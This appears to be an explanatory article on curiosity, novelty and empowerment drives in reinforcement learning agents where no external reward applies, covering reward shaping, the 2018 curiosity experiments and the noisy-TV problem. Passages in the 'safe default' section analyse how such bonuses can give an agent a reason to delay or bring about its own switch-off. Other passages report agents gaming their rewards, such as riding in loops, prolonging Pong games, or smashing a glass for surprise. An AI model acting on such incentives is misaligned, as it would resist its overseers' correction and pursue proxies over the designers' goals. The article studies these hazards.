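# Curiosity, novelty and empowerment as drivers of agent behaviour where no external reward is given

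## Rewards that leave part of the world unspecified

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, called the reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to collect larger rewards. The designer chooses which events earn which rewards, and this is often the only specification of what the agent should do. The specification never covers everything. For example, a reward for delivering parcels does not rank the things the agent could do when it has none to deliver.

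Researchers have built agents that still have something to pursue in situations their specified reward doesn't cover. Some earn a bonus for events they failed to predict (curiosity), some for places they have seldom visited (novelty-seeking), and some for positions from which their actions can strongly influence what they will later observe (empowerment). Designers mostly add these drives to help an agent find the reward they did specify. But the drives keep operating where there is no such reward, and there they alone determine what the agent does. Whether this is desirable depends on what the drives lead agents to do and on how rewards add up.

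### States, policies and returns

*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses a toy world that illustrates the basic terms. An agent stands in a corridor of cells, second from the left. The leftmost cell holds a coin worth a little, the rightmost holds a coin worth a lot, and the cells between are worth nothing. The agent's *state* is the cell it occupies. Its *actions* are to step left or right. The *reward* is the number it receives after each step. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in every state. "Always go right" is a policy, and so is choosing left or right with equal probability in every cell.

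The *return* is the sum of the rewards a policy brings, with each reward multiplied by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its value and a reward a hundred steps away about 37%. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

Suppose the small coin is worth 1 and lies one step to the left, while the large coin is worth 10 and lies twenty steps to the right. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, going right is worth about 8.2 and going left 0.99. At γ = 0.8, going right is worth only about 0.12 and going left 0.8, so the agent does better to go left. The best action therefore depends on the distance to each coin and the discount factor as well as on the rewards.

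### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

The distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic motivation comes from psychology. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, trace the term "intrinsically motivated" to a 1950 paper by Harry Harlow, who had watched rhesus monkeys work for hours at mechanical puzzles without reward. Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, give the standard definition of intrinsic motivation as doing an activity "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence". Extrinsic motivation is doing an activity, possibly the same one, for a separable consequence such as a grade or a wage.

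Telling the two kinds of motivation apart takes an experiment. Edward Deci's 1971 experiment is relevant here because it looked at what people do once no reward applies. *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes how twenty-four participants worked on spatial puzzles over three sessions. In the second session, Deci paid one group a dollar for each puzzle solved. In the middle of the first and last sessions, the experimenter left the room for some minutes, with magazines lying about, and an observer secretly timed how long each participant kept working on the puzzles. The paid group spent much less of this time on the puzzles in the last session than in the first, while the unpaid group's time fell by less. The effect was only marginally significant and the sample was tiny by modern standards, but the result went against the prevailing assumption that the two kinds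 of motivation simply add up.

In most artificial agents, a programmer adds the intrinsic and extrinsic rewards together, and needs a criterion for telling them apart. They can't be separated by whether they come from outside or inside the agent, because Singh and colleagues point out that all of an animal's reward signals arise inside the animal, including those that follow food. Barto and Şimşek, in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, distinguish them by purpose instead. An extrinsic reward function specifies a particular problem, such as playing backgammon, and an intrinsic one serves learning across a wide class of problems. But when Singh and colleagues searched by computer for the reward functions that made simulated agents fittest, they found no hard and fast feature that separated the two kinds.

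As a working definition, *extrinsic reward* is the number that the designer's reward function gives the agent for what happens in the environment. *Intrinsic reward* is a number the agent computes for itself from its own predictions, memory or options, regardless of the task. It needs no task, and in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) say one of its attractions is that it gives an agent an incentive to act when it has nothing in particular to attend to.

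### Undefined, zero and constant

A *reward-free region* is a part of the state space where the extrinsic reward is undefined or the same everywhere, so it gives no basis for preferring one behaviour to another. The term covers three cases that people often conflate.

The reward may be undefined, meaning that no number exists. The closest case with a worked-out theory is a reward that exists but never reaches the agent. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a human supervisor who hands out the rewards and then leaves. The agent now receives a symbol for "unobserved" instead of a number, but its task is the same because the supervisor, if present, would still give the same rewards. When a designer never considered the situation, there is no correct reward, even a hidden one. The two cases still look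 the same to the agent, because any value in the permitted range fits everything it has seen.

Kazemipour and colleagues have their agent assume the worst about rewards it can never observe. In their illustration, going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads either to a snake or to a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent never finds out which. After trying left enough times, it acts as if left leads to a snake, even if it leads to the treasure.

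A program that cannot represent a missing reward will probably store a zero, which is itself an assumption about the unspecified region. If every specified activity gives the agent a reward of −1 per step, a region with zero reward becomes the most attractive place in its world.

If the reward is zero everywhere the agent can go, every policy has a return of zero, so they all tie for best. In the common case of a *sparse* reward, most steps earn nothing, but policies that reach a reward still rank above those that do not. When all policies tie, something else has to determine the action, usually a detail of the software. For example, Parisi and colleagues' exploration algorithm settles ties between equally unexplored options by a fixed ordering, and in their illustration "left" comes first.

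The third case is a reward that is constant but not zero, say c for every step. If the agent runs for ever, this is harmless. Every policy earns c/(1 − γ), and they tie again. It stops being harmless as soon as the agent can affect when the episode ends, because a run of T steps earns c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which depends on T. With γ = 0.99 the returns are:

| Reward per step | Ends after 10 steps | Ends after 100 steps | Never ends |
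| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | 9.6 | 63.4 | 100 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −9.6 | −63.4 | −100 |

A constant reward refers to nothing in the world, yet an agent that receives +1 per step does best by prolonging the episode, and one that receives −1 does best by ending it as soon as possible. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note that +1 for each step alive and 0 on death is enough to produce a high score in the Atari game Breakout, where the player keeps a ball bouncing against a wall of bricks. They therefore removed the end-of-episode signal from their own experiments, which covered 54 environments, so that they would measure curiosity rather than survival.

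### How small a bonus is enough

Most agents with a built-in drive receive a single number at each step,

r = e + b·i,

where e is the extrinsic reward, i the intrinsic reward, and b a positive weight that the designer picks. The added term b·i is the *exploration bonus*. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, write the same sum without the weight and use the fact that the return is linear in the rewards. The total return therefore splits into an extrinsic part and an intrinsic part, R = R_E + b·R_I.

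Now let e be zero everywhere the agent can reach. Then R_E is zero for every policy, and the agent maximises b·R_I. Multiplying every policy's score by the same positive number does not change which policy scores highest, so b = 1000 and b = 0.000001 have the same best policy. A small weight limits the intrinsic reward's influence only where there is extrinsic reward to weigh against it.

Real learning algorithms weaken this effect slightly, because a very faint signal can get lost in noise or rounding. The common practice of rescaling the reward then restores it. In their work on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues divide the intrinsic reward by a running estimate of how much its return varies, which keeps the reward on a consistent scale across environments.

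At the border of the region, the sizes of the bonus and the extrinsic reward do matter, and a small repeated bonus can outweigh a much larger one-off reward. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the agent stands at a spot that gives a bonus of 0.01 a step for as long as it stays. A one-off extrinsic reward of 1, a hundred times the bonus, is fifty steps away, and the walk there gives no reward. Staying is worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 and leaving is worth 0.99^50, or about 0.61, so the agent stays.

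Letting the agent return to the same spot after fetching the reward does not help either. The reward is worth 0.61, and the bonus stream, which resumes after a hundred steps, is worth about 0.37 after discounting. The total of 0.97 is still less than the value of staying, which is 1. A higher discount factor increases the advantage of staying. At γ = 0.999, staying is worth 10 and leaving for good is worth about 0.95.

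The agent will still pursue the designer's task if the bonus fades. Suppose the 0.01 bonus shrinks by one per cent with every step the agent spends at the spot. Another step there is worth taking only while the bonus exceeds the value lost by delaying the distant reward, about 0.006. The bonus drops below that after some fifty steps, and the agent leaves. Barto and Şimşek warned that intrinsic rewards "effectively re-define the problem", and suggested making them transient so that the problem eventually reverts to the one the designer set.

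### A coin and an unread book

Whether a bonus for unpredicted events fades depends on why the agent failed to predict them. An agent watching a fair coin being tossed can do no better than forecast heads with probability one half. If it scores itself by squared error, it is off by 0.25 on every toss, however many it has seen. No amount of experience removes this *irreducible randomness*, or aleatoric uncertainty. An agent reading a book for the first time also cannot tell what the next page holds, but if it has a perfect memory, it will predict every page on the second reading. Uncertainty that experience can remove in this way is called *reducible ignorance*, or epistemic uncertainty.

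Most situations mix the two. If the agent does not know that the coin is fair, the early tosses teach it something, and after a thousand it can estimate the chance of heads to within a couple of percentage points. By then it has little left to learn about the coin, but its error in predicting the next toss is as large as ever. A bonus equal to the error therefore continues indefinitely for the coin, like the 0.01 that never fades, while the same bonus for the book disappears.

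The error alone does not show which of these is causing it. Burda and colleagues, in the random-network paper, list four sources of error: too few similar examples, randomness in the outcome, a model that lacks the necessary information or is too simple, and a training process that fails to find the best model available. Only the shortage of examples marks a place worth exploring. Because a model may lack information or be too simple, whether an error is "irreducible" depends partly on the agent. The order of a shuffled deck is fixed, but each draw is effectively random to an agent that sees only the backs of the cards.

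### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

There is a kind of bonus that provably does not compete with the designer's task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced it under the name *potential-based reward shaping*. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher the closer the state is to a goal. Each move from s to s′ then earns an extra

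F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Bahrpeyma (2026) sets out the proof in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. In the discounted sum over a whole run, the potential of each intermediate state is added on arrival and subtracted on departure with the same discount, so the two terms cancel. This leaves −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting state's potential, and a final term that shrinks to zero as the run goes on. Every policy from that start receives the same constant, so their ranking does not change.

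Suppose the earlier spot has a potential of 1 and everywhere else has 0. Stepping onto it now gives a reward of 0.99. Each further step there gives 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and if the agent stays forever, the discounted sum of those losses is exactly 0.99, so it gains nothing by lingering. Potential-based shaping also gives the agent no net gain from going round in circles, unlike the extra reward that Randløv and Alstrøm used in 1998 to train an agent to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal. That reward seemed reasonable, but the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect it over and over.

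In tasks that end, the guarantee usually requires a potential of zero in the final states; otherwise the agent can gain extra reward by choosing where to stop. Among extra rewards that depend only on the move, no form except the potential form is safe in every environment, though some are safe in particular ones. Curiosity and novelty bonuses generally do not have the potential form, so the policies that maximise the combined reward are generally not optimal for the original task, as Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) state in *BAMDP Shaping*.

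Several groups have therefore converted such bonuses into a form based on a potential. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (2024)* presents methods that convert an arbitrary bonus into an extended potential form for tasks that end. In the more general method, as Bahrpeyma describes it, the agent has lost every unit of bonus it gained by the time the episode ends. Lidayan and colleagues let the potential depend on the agent's whole history. One of their examples is the number of different states visited so far, which never falls and must eventually stop rising in a finite world. They proved that with a bounded potential of this kind, a learner cannot settle on a policy that maximises the combined reward at the expense of the real one.

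All this protects the designer's task, but a reward-free region has no such task. There, a bonus that adds the same constant to every policy leaves them all still tied. Such a bonus may still affect the order in which a learner tries things. Bahrpeyma notes that, for simple learners that keep a table of values, shaping amounts to starting from different initial estimates. But it cannot specify what the agent should end up doing. A drive that does specify this has to change the ranking of policies, so it must be judged as a goal in its own right.

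### What a safe default would have to satisfy

An agent has a *safe default* if it does no lasting harm and does not resist correction when the designer has specified nothing. Four conditions make this definition more precise.

Someone should be able to undo the agent's effects with tolerable effort, because the designer may fill in the missing reward later, and it may turn out to be strongly negative. Assuming the worst about unknown outcomes does not by itself ensure this. The agent that Kazemipour and colleagues describe rules out going left only after it has gone left a number of times, and by then it may already have broken something.

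The agent's use of energy, computing time, money, material or any other resource should have a limit fixed in advance. As the weight argument shows, this limit has to come from outside the drive. When the extrinsic reward is zero, there is no penalty for using resources, so the best policy will use any amount of electricity for the slightest increase in the bonus.

The agent should yield when the designer adds a reward or switches the agent off. A small added reward may not be enough. In the border example, the agent would leave its spot for good only if the new reward exceeded about 1.65, and a designer who does not know the size of the bonus cannot know that figure. A bonus that is never negative, like the +1 a step in Breakout, can also give the agent a reason to avoid being switched off. Being switched off forfeits whatever the agent would still have collected, so the best policy may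 include an action that postpones it if that action sacrifices little reward. A steady negative reward gives the agent a reason to bring the switch-off about. A safe default should give the agent no reason to delay or cause its own switch-off.

Finally, the designer should be able to predict roughly what the agent will do. Doing nothing seems the simplest way to meet this condition, though it has its own difficulties in a world that keeps changing. Curiosity and novelty bonuses make behaviour harder to predict because they depend on the agent's history. If two copies of the same program are in the same room and only one has been there before, they will have different incentives to stay.

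## What agents do when rewarded only for surprise or novelty

The simplest way to base a bonus on an agent's history is to count its visits to each state. Each time the agent enters a state s, the program adds one to a counter n(s) and awards a bonus that shrinks as the counter grows. Burda and colleagues list the two usual forms of this *novelty bonus*, 1/n and 1/√n, in the random-network paper. Both equal 1 on the first visit. By the hundredth, 1/n has fallen to 0.01 and 1/√n to 0.1. Ten thousand visits to a single state earn a total of about 10 under 1/n and about 199 under 1/√n. Both totals grow without limit, but each visit earns less than the one before, so an agent that can reach new states does better to move on.

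Counting visits fails when the agent sees its world as images, because most screens never repeat and so all look equally new. In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues addressed this with *pseudo-counts*. Their agent uses a model that assigns a probability to each screen, and measures how much that probability rises after one more sighting. Suppose the model gives a screen a probability of 1%. Another sighting nearly doubles that figure, to 2 in 101, if it was based on one sighting in 100, but barely changes it if it was based on 50 in 5,000. The agent calculates the pseudo-count from the size of the rise, and a screen it has never seen can have a count above zero if it resembles familiar ones.

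### Paying for prediction errors

*Prediction-error curiosity* replaces the tally with a forecast. The agent learns a *forward model*, which takes the present observation x_t and the action a_t and predicts the next observation. The agent then acts and compares the prediction with what it sees. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues define the reward as

r_t = −log p(φ(x_{t+1}) | x_t, a_t).

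Here φ turns an observation into a list of numbers, its *features*, and p is the probability that the forward model assigned to the features that then appeared. The reward, −log p, is called *surprisal*. With natural logarithms, it is 0 for an outcome assigned a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

In practice, the forward model f outputs a single prediction instead of a probability for every possible outcome. If that prediction is treated as the centre of a bell curve of fixed width, −log p equals the squared distance between prediction and outcome, apart from constants. The agents in the study therefore receive the squared error, ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖², as their reward.

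The choice of φ decides what can count as a surprise. Burda and colleagues wanted features that are compact, sufficient (they keep everything important) and stable (they stay the same while the agent learns, so that the reward doesn't drift for no good reason). They compared four kinds, and none has all three properties for certain:

| Features | How the agent gets them | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
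| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixels | Uses the raw image | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random features | Passes the image through a neural network whose random weights never change | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| Variational autoencoder | Learns to compress the image into a few numbers and rebuild it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inverse dynamics | Learns to work out, from two successive images, which action came between them | Yes | Maybe | No |

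Pixels keep all the information in an image, much of it irrelevant, and small prediction errors across the background can outweigh the error on the one object that moved. Inverse-dynamics features tend to leave out whatever the agent cannot affect, which removes some noise but may also remove something important.

### Imitating a random network

*Random network distillation* rewards novelty without forecasting. A target network f, whose weights are random and frozen, turns each observation into a list of arbitrary numbers. A second network f̂, the predictor, learns to output the same numbers from the same observation. The bonus for arriving at s_{t+1} is the predictor's squared error, ‖f̂(s_{t+1}) − f(s_{t+1})‖². Because the predictor trains on what the agent has seen, its error is small in familiar places and large in unfamiliar ones.

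Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, varied the share of the other digit, and measured the error on new examples of it. The error was smaller when the predictor had trained on more examples of that digit. Ordinary training also did not generalise so far that the predictor copied the target network everywhere, which would have removed the bonus even in places the agent had never been.

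The predictor's target hardly matters. Burda and colleagues note that even learning to output zero for every observation can serve as an exploration bonus, since the error tends to fall on observations like those the network has trained on. An agent could therefore drive this bonus to zero without learning anything about what its actions do. Although random network distillation computes its bonus as a prediction error, the bonus behaves like a visit count for images, so the method belongs with the novelty bonuses.

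### Fifty-four environments without a score

Before 2018, researchers had mostly used curiosity to supplement a score, and the few experiments without one were small. In 2018, Burda and colleagues were the first to test curiosity alone across many environments. They used 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two robot simulations, a two-player version of Pong and two three-dimensional mazes, one of which contained a television. The agents received only images, with no score or signal that an episode had ended. The researchers used the score only to evaluate the agents.

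Agents with inverse-dynamics features collected more game reward than a random player in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. For most of the training period, the shares were about 71% and 67%. This is a low bar, because a random player ignores what is on the screen, but in some games the curious agents scored about as well as agents trained on the score. Using raw pixels as features worked badly in every environment. Inverse-dynamics features beat random ones in only 55% of the games, so for Atari a network with random weights was nearly as good as a trained one.

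In Breakout, an agent rewarded only for surprisal can score points by accident. The game gives points when the ball knocks out a brick. Each missing brick also makes the pattern more complicated and the next screen harder to predict, so the agent is rewarded for breaking bricks even though it ignores the score.

In other games, the agents did not play as the designers intended. In Pong, the curious agent's episodes grew longer while its score levelled off. OpenAI, where several of the researchers worked, describes this agent as prolonging the game instead of winning it. In Bowling, the agent did better than agents trained directly on a clipped version of the score. OpenAI guesses that it was attracted to the scoreboard, which flashes unpredictably after a strike.

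In Atlantis and Ice Hockey the curious agents did worse than random play, and in a few games they seemed to drive the score down. Burda and colleagues suggest that the score may have little to do with exploring, or that the agents may explore badly, but they do not determine which explanation applies to which game.

The other environments gave more striking behaviour:

- In Super Mario Bros., the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. This took 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel. With the 128 copies that most of the other experiments used, it got less far.
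- In the juggling simulation, a paddle faced two balls, and the agent learned to intercept and strike them. The researchers counted bounces, which increased with training.
- The simulated ant has eight controllable joints and normally earns reward for progress along a track. Without that reward it developed a walk, in whatever direction it liked.
- In two-player Pong, a single curious network controlled both paddles. Rallies grew longer and longer until they broke the emulator, the program that imitates the old console. It began cycling through background colours and stopped responding to the paddles.

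The Mario agent also carried some of its skill to new levels. After training on the first level, agents with either kind of features learned the second faster than agents starting from scratch. On the third level, which has a night-time colour scheme, only the agent with inverse-dynamics features benefited from its earlier training.

### Why the agents avoid dying

Most of these agents learned to avoid dying, although they received no penalty for it. With no end-of-episode signal, death is one more transition, which Burda and colleagues describe as "to be avoided only if it is boring". In most of the games it is very boring, because it sends the agent back to the opening screen, which the agent has seen thousands of times and predicts almost perfectly.

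A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the agent receives a bonus of 1 per step at the furthest point it has reached, and nothing during the 100 steps it takes to get back there from the start. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying alive is worth 100 and dying is worth about 37, so death lowers the agent's return by about 63 even though its reward includes no penalty for dying.

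If the agent had received the usual end-of-episode signal, it would have lost the full 100 by dying. Removing the signal therefore makes the agent take more risks. In the random-network paper, Burda and colleagues defend this with the example of a player, Alice, who attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. If she counted everything after "game over" as worth nothing, she might never try. Her real loss from failing is the time it takes to replay the dull early part.

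This kind of caution depends on where the agent restarts after dying. If the start had as much left to discover as the place the agent had reached, the agent would lose nothing by dying. A first death of a new kind can even earn a bonus. Burda and colleagues plotted the bonus at each step of an episode of Montezuma's Revenge, and several of the spikes came when the agent lost a life. In Crafter, a Minecraft-like survival game used in later studies, each death puts the player in a newly generated world, so an agent seeking new terrain should have much less reason to stay alive, though it would lose its tools by dying.

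### Montezuma's Revenge without a score

Montezuma's Revenge was the hardest of the standard Atari games for learning agents. The player climbs through 24 rooms in the first level, avoiding skulls and gaps and collecting keys for locked doors. Rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, and an agent acting at random leaves the first room once every few million steps.

Burda and colleagues trained agents on the random-network bonus alone. These agents consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one found 21 in a single run. As with Alice, the agents explored more when the bonuses continued after "game over". In the best setting, four of the five runs reached a top score of 6,700. That is higher than the average human score of 4,753, but the agents' score comes from their best episodes rather than typical ones.

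The agents didn't keep scoring at that level. Picking up a key earns points and also lets the agent reach new rooms, so at first the score rose as the agent explored. Once the agent had handled the same objects many times, the bonus for doing so was gone and it had no reason to continue. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, averaged the game reward over whole training runs of 100 million frames. By that measure, the random-network agent earned about a twentieth as much when it didn't receive the score as when it also received the score.

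Novelty was also a poor guide in tasks that required patience. The level has four keys and six doors, each key works only once, and the last room lies behind two doors. To reach that room, the agent has to leave two easier doors shut. Opening a nearby door brings an immediate reward, and even agents that received both the score and the bonus rarely learned to save their keys.

### Do designed games reward novelty?

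Burda and colleagues attribute the curiosity-driven agents' scores to the way games are designed. Game designers are good at leading players from one interesting thing to the next, so an agent that looks for new sights in a well-made game will also make progress.

This is plausible, but the 54-environment study doesn't test it, because the researchers did not vary how the games were designed. At least two other things could produce the same scores. If a game sends the player back to the start after each death, curious agents play carefully, whatever the quality of the level design. The screen also often shows the score, and OpenAI points out that an agent is rewarded for a change in the displayed score if the change is hard to predict. Where that happens, as it may have in Bowling, the agent receives some of the extrinsic reward through the screen images.

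Matusch and colleagues recorded seven kinds of agent in three Atari games and five kinds in Minecraft. These included agents that acted at random and agents trained on the game score, a curiosity reward or both. For each agent in each game, they calculated the *input entropy*, which is high when an agent sees many different screens about equally often. Across the 26 combinations of agent and game, input entropy had a correlation of 0.54 with game reward. It had a correlation of 0.89 with human likeness, measured as the overlap between the screens an agent saw and those that human players saw.

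The results may differ between games in ways the pooled figure doesn't show. In Breakout, the two kinds of curious agent that trained without the score earned more reward per step (0.070 and 0.079) than a conventional agent that trained on it (0.058). In the submarine game Seaquest, they earned about as much as the random player, roughly a fifth of what the conventional agent earned. In Montezuma's Revenge, the correlations between game reward and the three drives that Matusch and colleagues measured were between 0.00 and 0.19. With only seven agents per game, none of the single-game correlations is statistically significant, so the differences between games could be due to chance.

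The results support a weaker version of the explanation. Designed games seem to lead novelty-seeking agents to the places people go, but less reliably to points. Even this conclusion calls for some caution, because Matusch and colleagues shrank every screen to 8 by 8 pixels before comparing them and did not know what instructions the human players had received.

### Worlds nobody designed

Designers also give most games few easy sources of variety. In Breakout or Mario, an agent has to get better at the game to see something new. In Minecraft, however, the player can look around freely, and the random agent achieved the highest input entropy of any agent by swinging the camera around. Input entropy does not distinguish this behaviour from discovering a cave.

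*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves that the problem can affect even a perfect reward-maximiser. In its example, a machine has a display and an alarm that will ring either once, at an unknown time, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice to inspect the machine or to play. Inspecting immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display blank from then on. Playing keeps the display showing digits and colours according to a partly random rule that the agent already knows. Playing teaches the agent nothing that inspecting would not, because the agent could use the rule to generate such a display itself.

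An agent with a bonus based on 1/√n still plays. In every run of 64 steps or more, all the policies that maximise the bonus skip the inspection, because a blank display repeats one observation while an active one keeps producing four different ones. An agent earning surprisal makes the same choice at every discount factor. Viteri and colleagues built this environment to demonstrate the problem, and their result concerns the best policies under each bonus, so it doesn't show how often real learners fall into such traps. But it does show that neither bonus itself favours useful knowledge over mere variety, a preference that the level designer supplied in Atari.

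Outside designed environments, there is no general reason for new things to be in the same places as valuable ones, or for dangerous things to send the agent back to a familiar opening screen. An agent's behaviour there will depend on where it can most easily find variety, and high scores in Breakout are of very little use in predicting it.

### What has changed since 2018

The closest successor to the 2018 experiments is *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, November 2026), which tests 24 different drives in the same agent, DreamerV3. This agent learns a model of its world and practises inside that model. Burda and colleagues measured the score an agent happened to earn while exploring. Keller and colleagues instead let the agent explore on intrinsic reward alone, then train a separate policy for a real task inside the learned model, with no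 further practice in the environment. They compare the result with an agent that had the task's reward from the beginning. Under this test, an agent that ignored the points while exploring can still do well, provided it learned how the world works.

On 25 simulated body-control tasks, many of the drives reached 100% of the comparison agent's performance after a million steps of exploration. In Craftax, a fast version of Crafter in which the player gathers materials and builds tools, the best drive reached 51% after five million steps of learning from images. Plain prediction error, essentially the 2018 reward, did very well there, while many of the more elaborate drives did no better than random exploration. The strongest results on tasks of this sort came from Never Give Up, a drive that multiplies novelty within the current episode by novelty over the agent's lifetime. Much of the progress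 since 2018 therefore seems to come from the agents that use the drives more than from the drives themselves.

People still explore much faster than these agents. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, gave 24 adults and 26 children up to 20 minutes with the game Crafter, without telling them any objective. The adults outscored two kinds of intrinsically motivated agent on all five measures of exploration, and the agents needed over a hundred times as many steps to reach similar performance. Agents with a hand-made reward also beat the intrinsically motivated ones on most measures. However, that comparison favoured the agents with the hand-made reward, because it was given for in-game achievements and four of the five measures count those achievements. The adults had an advantage too, as most had played video games before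 and about half had played Minecraft.

Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) report in *GameBoyWorlds* that curiosity alone does not clear human-designed games as complex as the ten Game Boy titles they used, which include Pokémon and Zelda games. Their agents earned a bonus for frames unlike any earlier frame in the same episode. Each agent's memory was blank at the start of an episode, so the same discovery earned the bonus again every time, and agents often learned one route to one rewarding event, such as entering a new map. To address this, the researchers ran several generations of agents and loaded each generation's memory with what the earlier ones had found.

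The researchers then had a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, study recordings of the most novel moments and write itself a guide to the game, a use of curiosity that nobody was trying in 2018. With the guide, the model's success rate rose from 72% to 88% in Bomberman Pocket but fell by more than a quarter in the detective game Deja Vu. Across all the games it rose only from 40.7% to 41.5%, so learning from unusual moments helped only sometimes.

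*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which an agent learns which later states tend to follow from its present state and action, and gets more reward where the future is hard to predict from the present. With no external reward, a simulated humanoid in a U-shaped maze learned to escape by jumping over the wall. None of the other exploration methods compared, including random network distillation, produced this behaviour. In Craftax, the method also unlocked more achievements than random network distillation and two other well-known bonuses.

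Mohamed and colleagues say that one advantage of their reward is that it does not fade. The bonuses from random network distillation and the older curiosity method shrink towards zero as the agent covers the available states, and an agent in a reward-free region then has no preference at all. In a simplified analysis of the newer reward, Mohamed and colleagues found no easily reached point at which the agent's behaviour would settle, so the set of states it visits keeps changing as training continues. This is useful for exploring a maze, but as a default for situations the designer never considered, it makes the agent harder to predict. A bonus that never fades will also keep competing with the reward for any task the designer adds later.

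## The noisy-TV problem

The *noisy-TV problem* can arise when an agent is rewarded for failing to predict what it will see next. In a maze, such an agent gets less reward from the corridors as it learns its way around. If it then finds a television showing static, it can never learn to predict the next frame, so the reward for watching doesn't shrink and the agent stays. Researchers now use "noisy TV" for any source of irreducible randomness that attracts an agent rewarded for prediction error.

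The noisy-TV problem is about as old as the prediction-error reward. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding prediction errors in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991), and he dates the first implementation to 1990 in a later survey (Schmidhuber, 2010). Bhaskara and Wang write the original reward as the distance between the predicted and actual next state, without the features and squaring of the 2018 experiments, in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026). Schmidhuber expected this reward to produce boredom as well as curiosity. Because the model learns from its mistakes, a situation the agent has provoked many times stops earning reward, and the agent moves on to something it cannot yet predict.

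Rewarding an agent for its model's prediction error works only where the model can learn. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), Schmidhuber pointed out that in a partly random environment the agent will focus on whatever is "inherently unpredictable" and keep earning reward there, although its model cannot improve. He proposed rewarding improvement in the model's predictions instead of their error.

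In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), Schmidhuber contrasts two agents with equally uninteresting lives. One always stays in the dark, where nothing changes, and the other sits in front of a screen of white noise. A reward for prediction error gets the first agent out of the dark but keeps the second in front of the screen. In 2018, Burda and colleagues called the noisy TV a common thought experiment, and *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a paper on agents built from language models, still describes it as a well-known difficulty.

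### Why a perfect model doesn't help

A short calculation makes the argument exact. Suppose that after some action the next observation x′ has a true probability P(x′), and that the agent's forward model gives it a probability q(x′). The reward is the surprisal, −log q(x′). On average the agent earns

Σ P(x′) · (−log q(x′)) = H(P) + D(P‖q).

Here H(P) = −Σ P(x′) log P(x′) is the *entropy* of the transition, a measure of how random it is. D(P‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match. Learning can shrink D but cannot change H, which depends only on the world.

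With a perfect forward model, D is zero, so the expected reward is the entropy of the transition, as Burda and colleagues note in the large-scale study. An agent that maximises this reward therefore seeks out the most random transitions it can reach. How far it will travel to reach them depends on the discount factor. Suppose the agent earns 2 bits per step where it is and could earn 3 bits per step elsewhere, but earns nothing on the way. At γ = 0.99, moving is the better choice if the distance is at most 40 steps.

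The agents in the 54-environment study were rewarded for squared prediction error rather than true surprisal, which changes what attracts them. The best single prediction is the average outcome, which leaves an expected squared error equal to the variance. A display that shows the numbers 1 to 8 equally often has an entropy of 3 bits and a variance of 5.25, while one that shows 0 and 10 equally often has an entropy of 1 bit and a variance of 25. An agent rewarded for surprisal prefers the first display, and one rewarded for squared error prefers the second.

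The calculation doesn't require the source of randomness to be harmless. If the agent can't predict how a glass will shatter, but can predict that a glass left on the table will stay there, it gets more reward by pushing the glass off.

### Eight channels and a corridor

Suppose the television has eight channels, and each press of a button switches to one of them at random. Once the model has learned that every channel has a probability of 1/8, each press gives the agent a reward of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The agent has never entered the corridor next to the television, which is learnable and gives a reward of 10/n bits on the n-th visit.

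| Visit or press | Corridor (bits) | Television (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 10 | 3 |
| 2nd | 5 | 3 |
| 3rd | 3.3 | 3 |
| 4th | 2.5 | 3 |
| 10th | 1 | 3 |
| 100th | 0.1 | 3 |

The agent visits the corridor three times. After that, the television always gives more intrinsic reward than another visit would. Adding corridors only delays this. With a hundred corridors, the agent would make three hundred visits and then press the button indefinitely.

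The television also makes the agent less willing to travel. Three visits to a new corridor earn 18.3 bits, 9.3 more than three presses. But the agent forgoes 3 bits with each step it walks, because it could have pressed again instead. Ignoring discounting, a new corridor isn't worth visiting if the round trip takes more than three steps. Without the television, the agent would walk any distance to see it.

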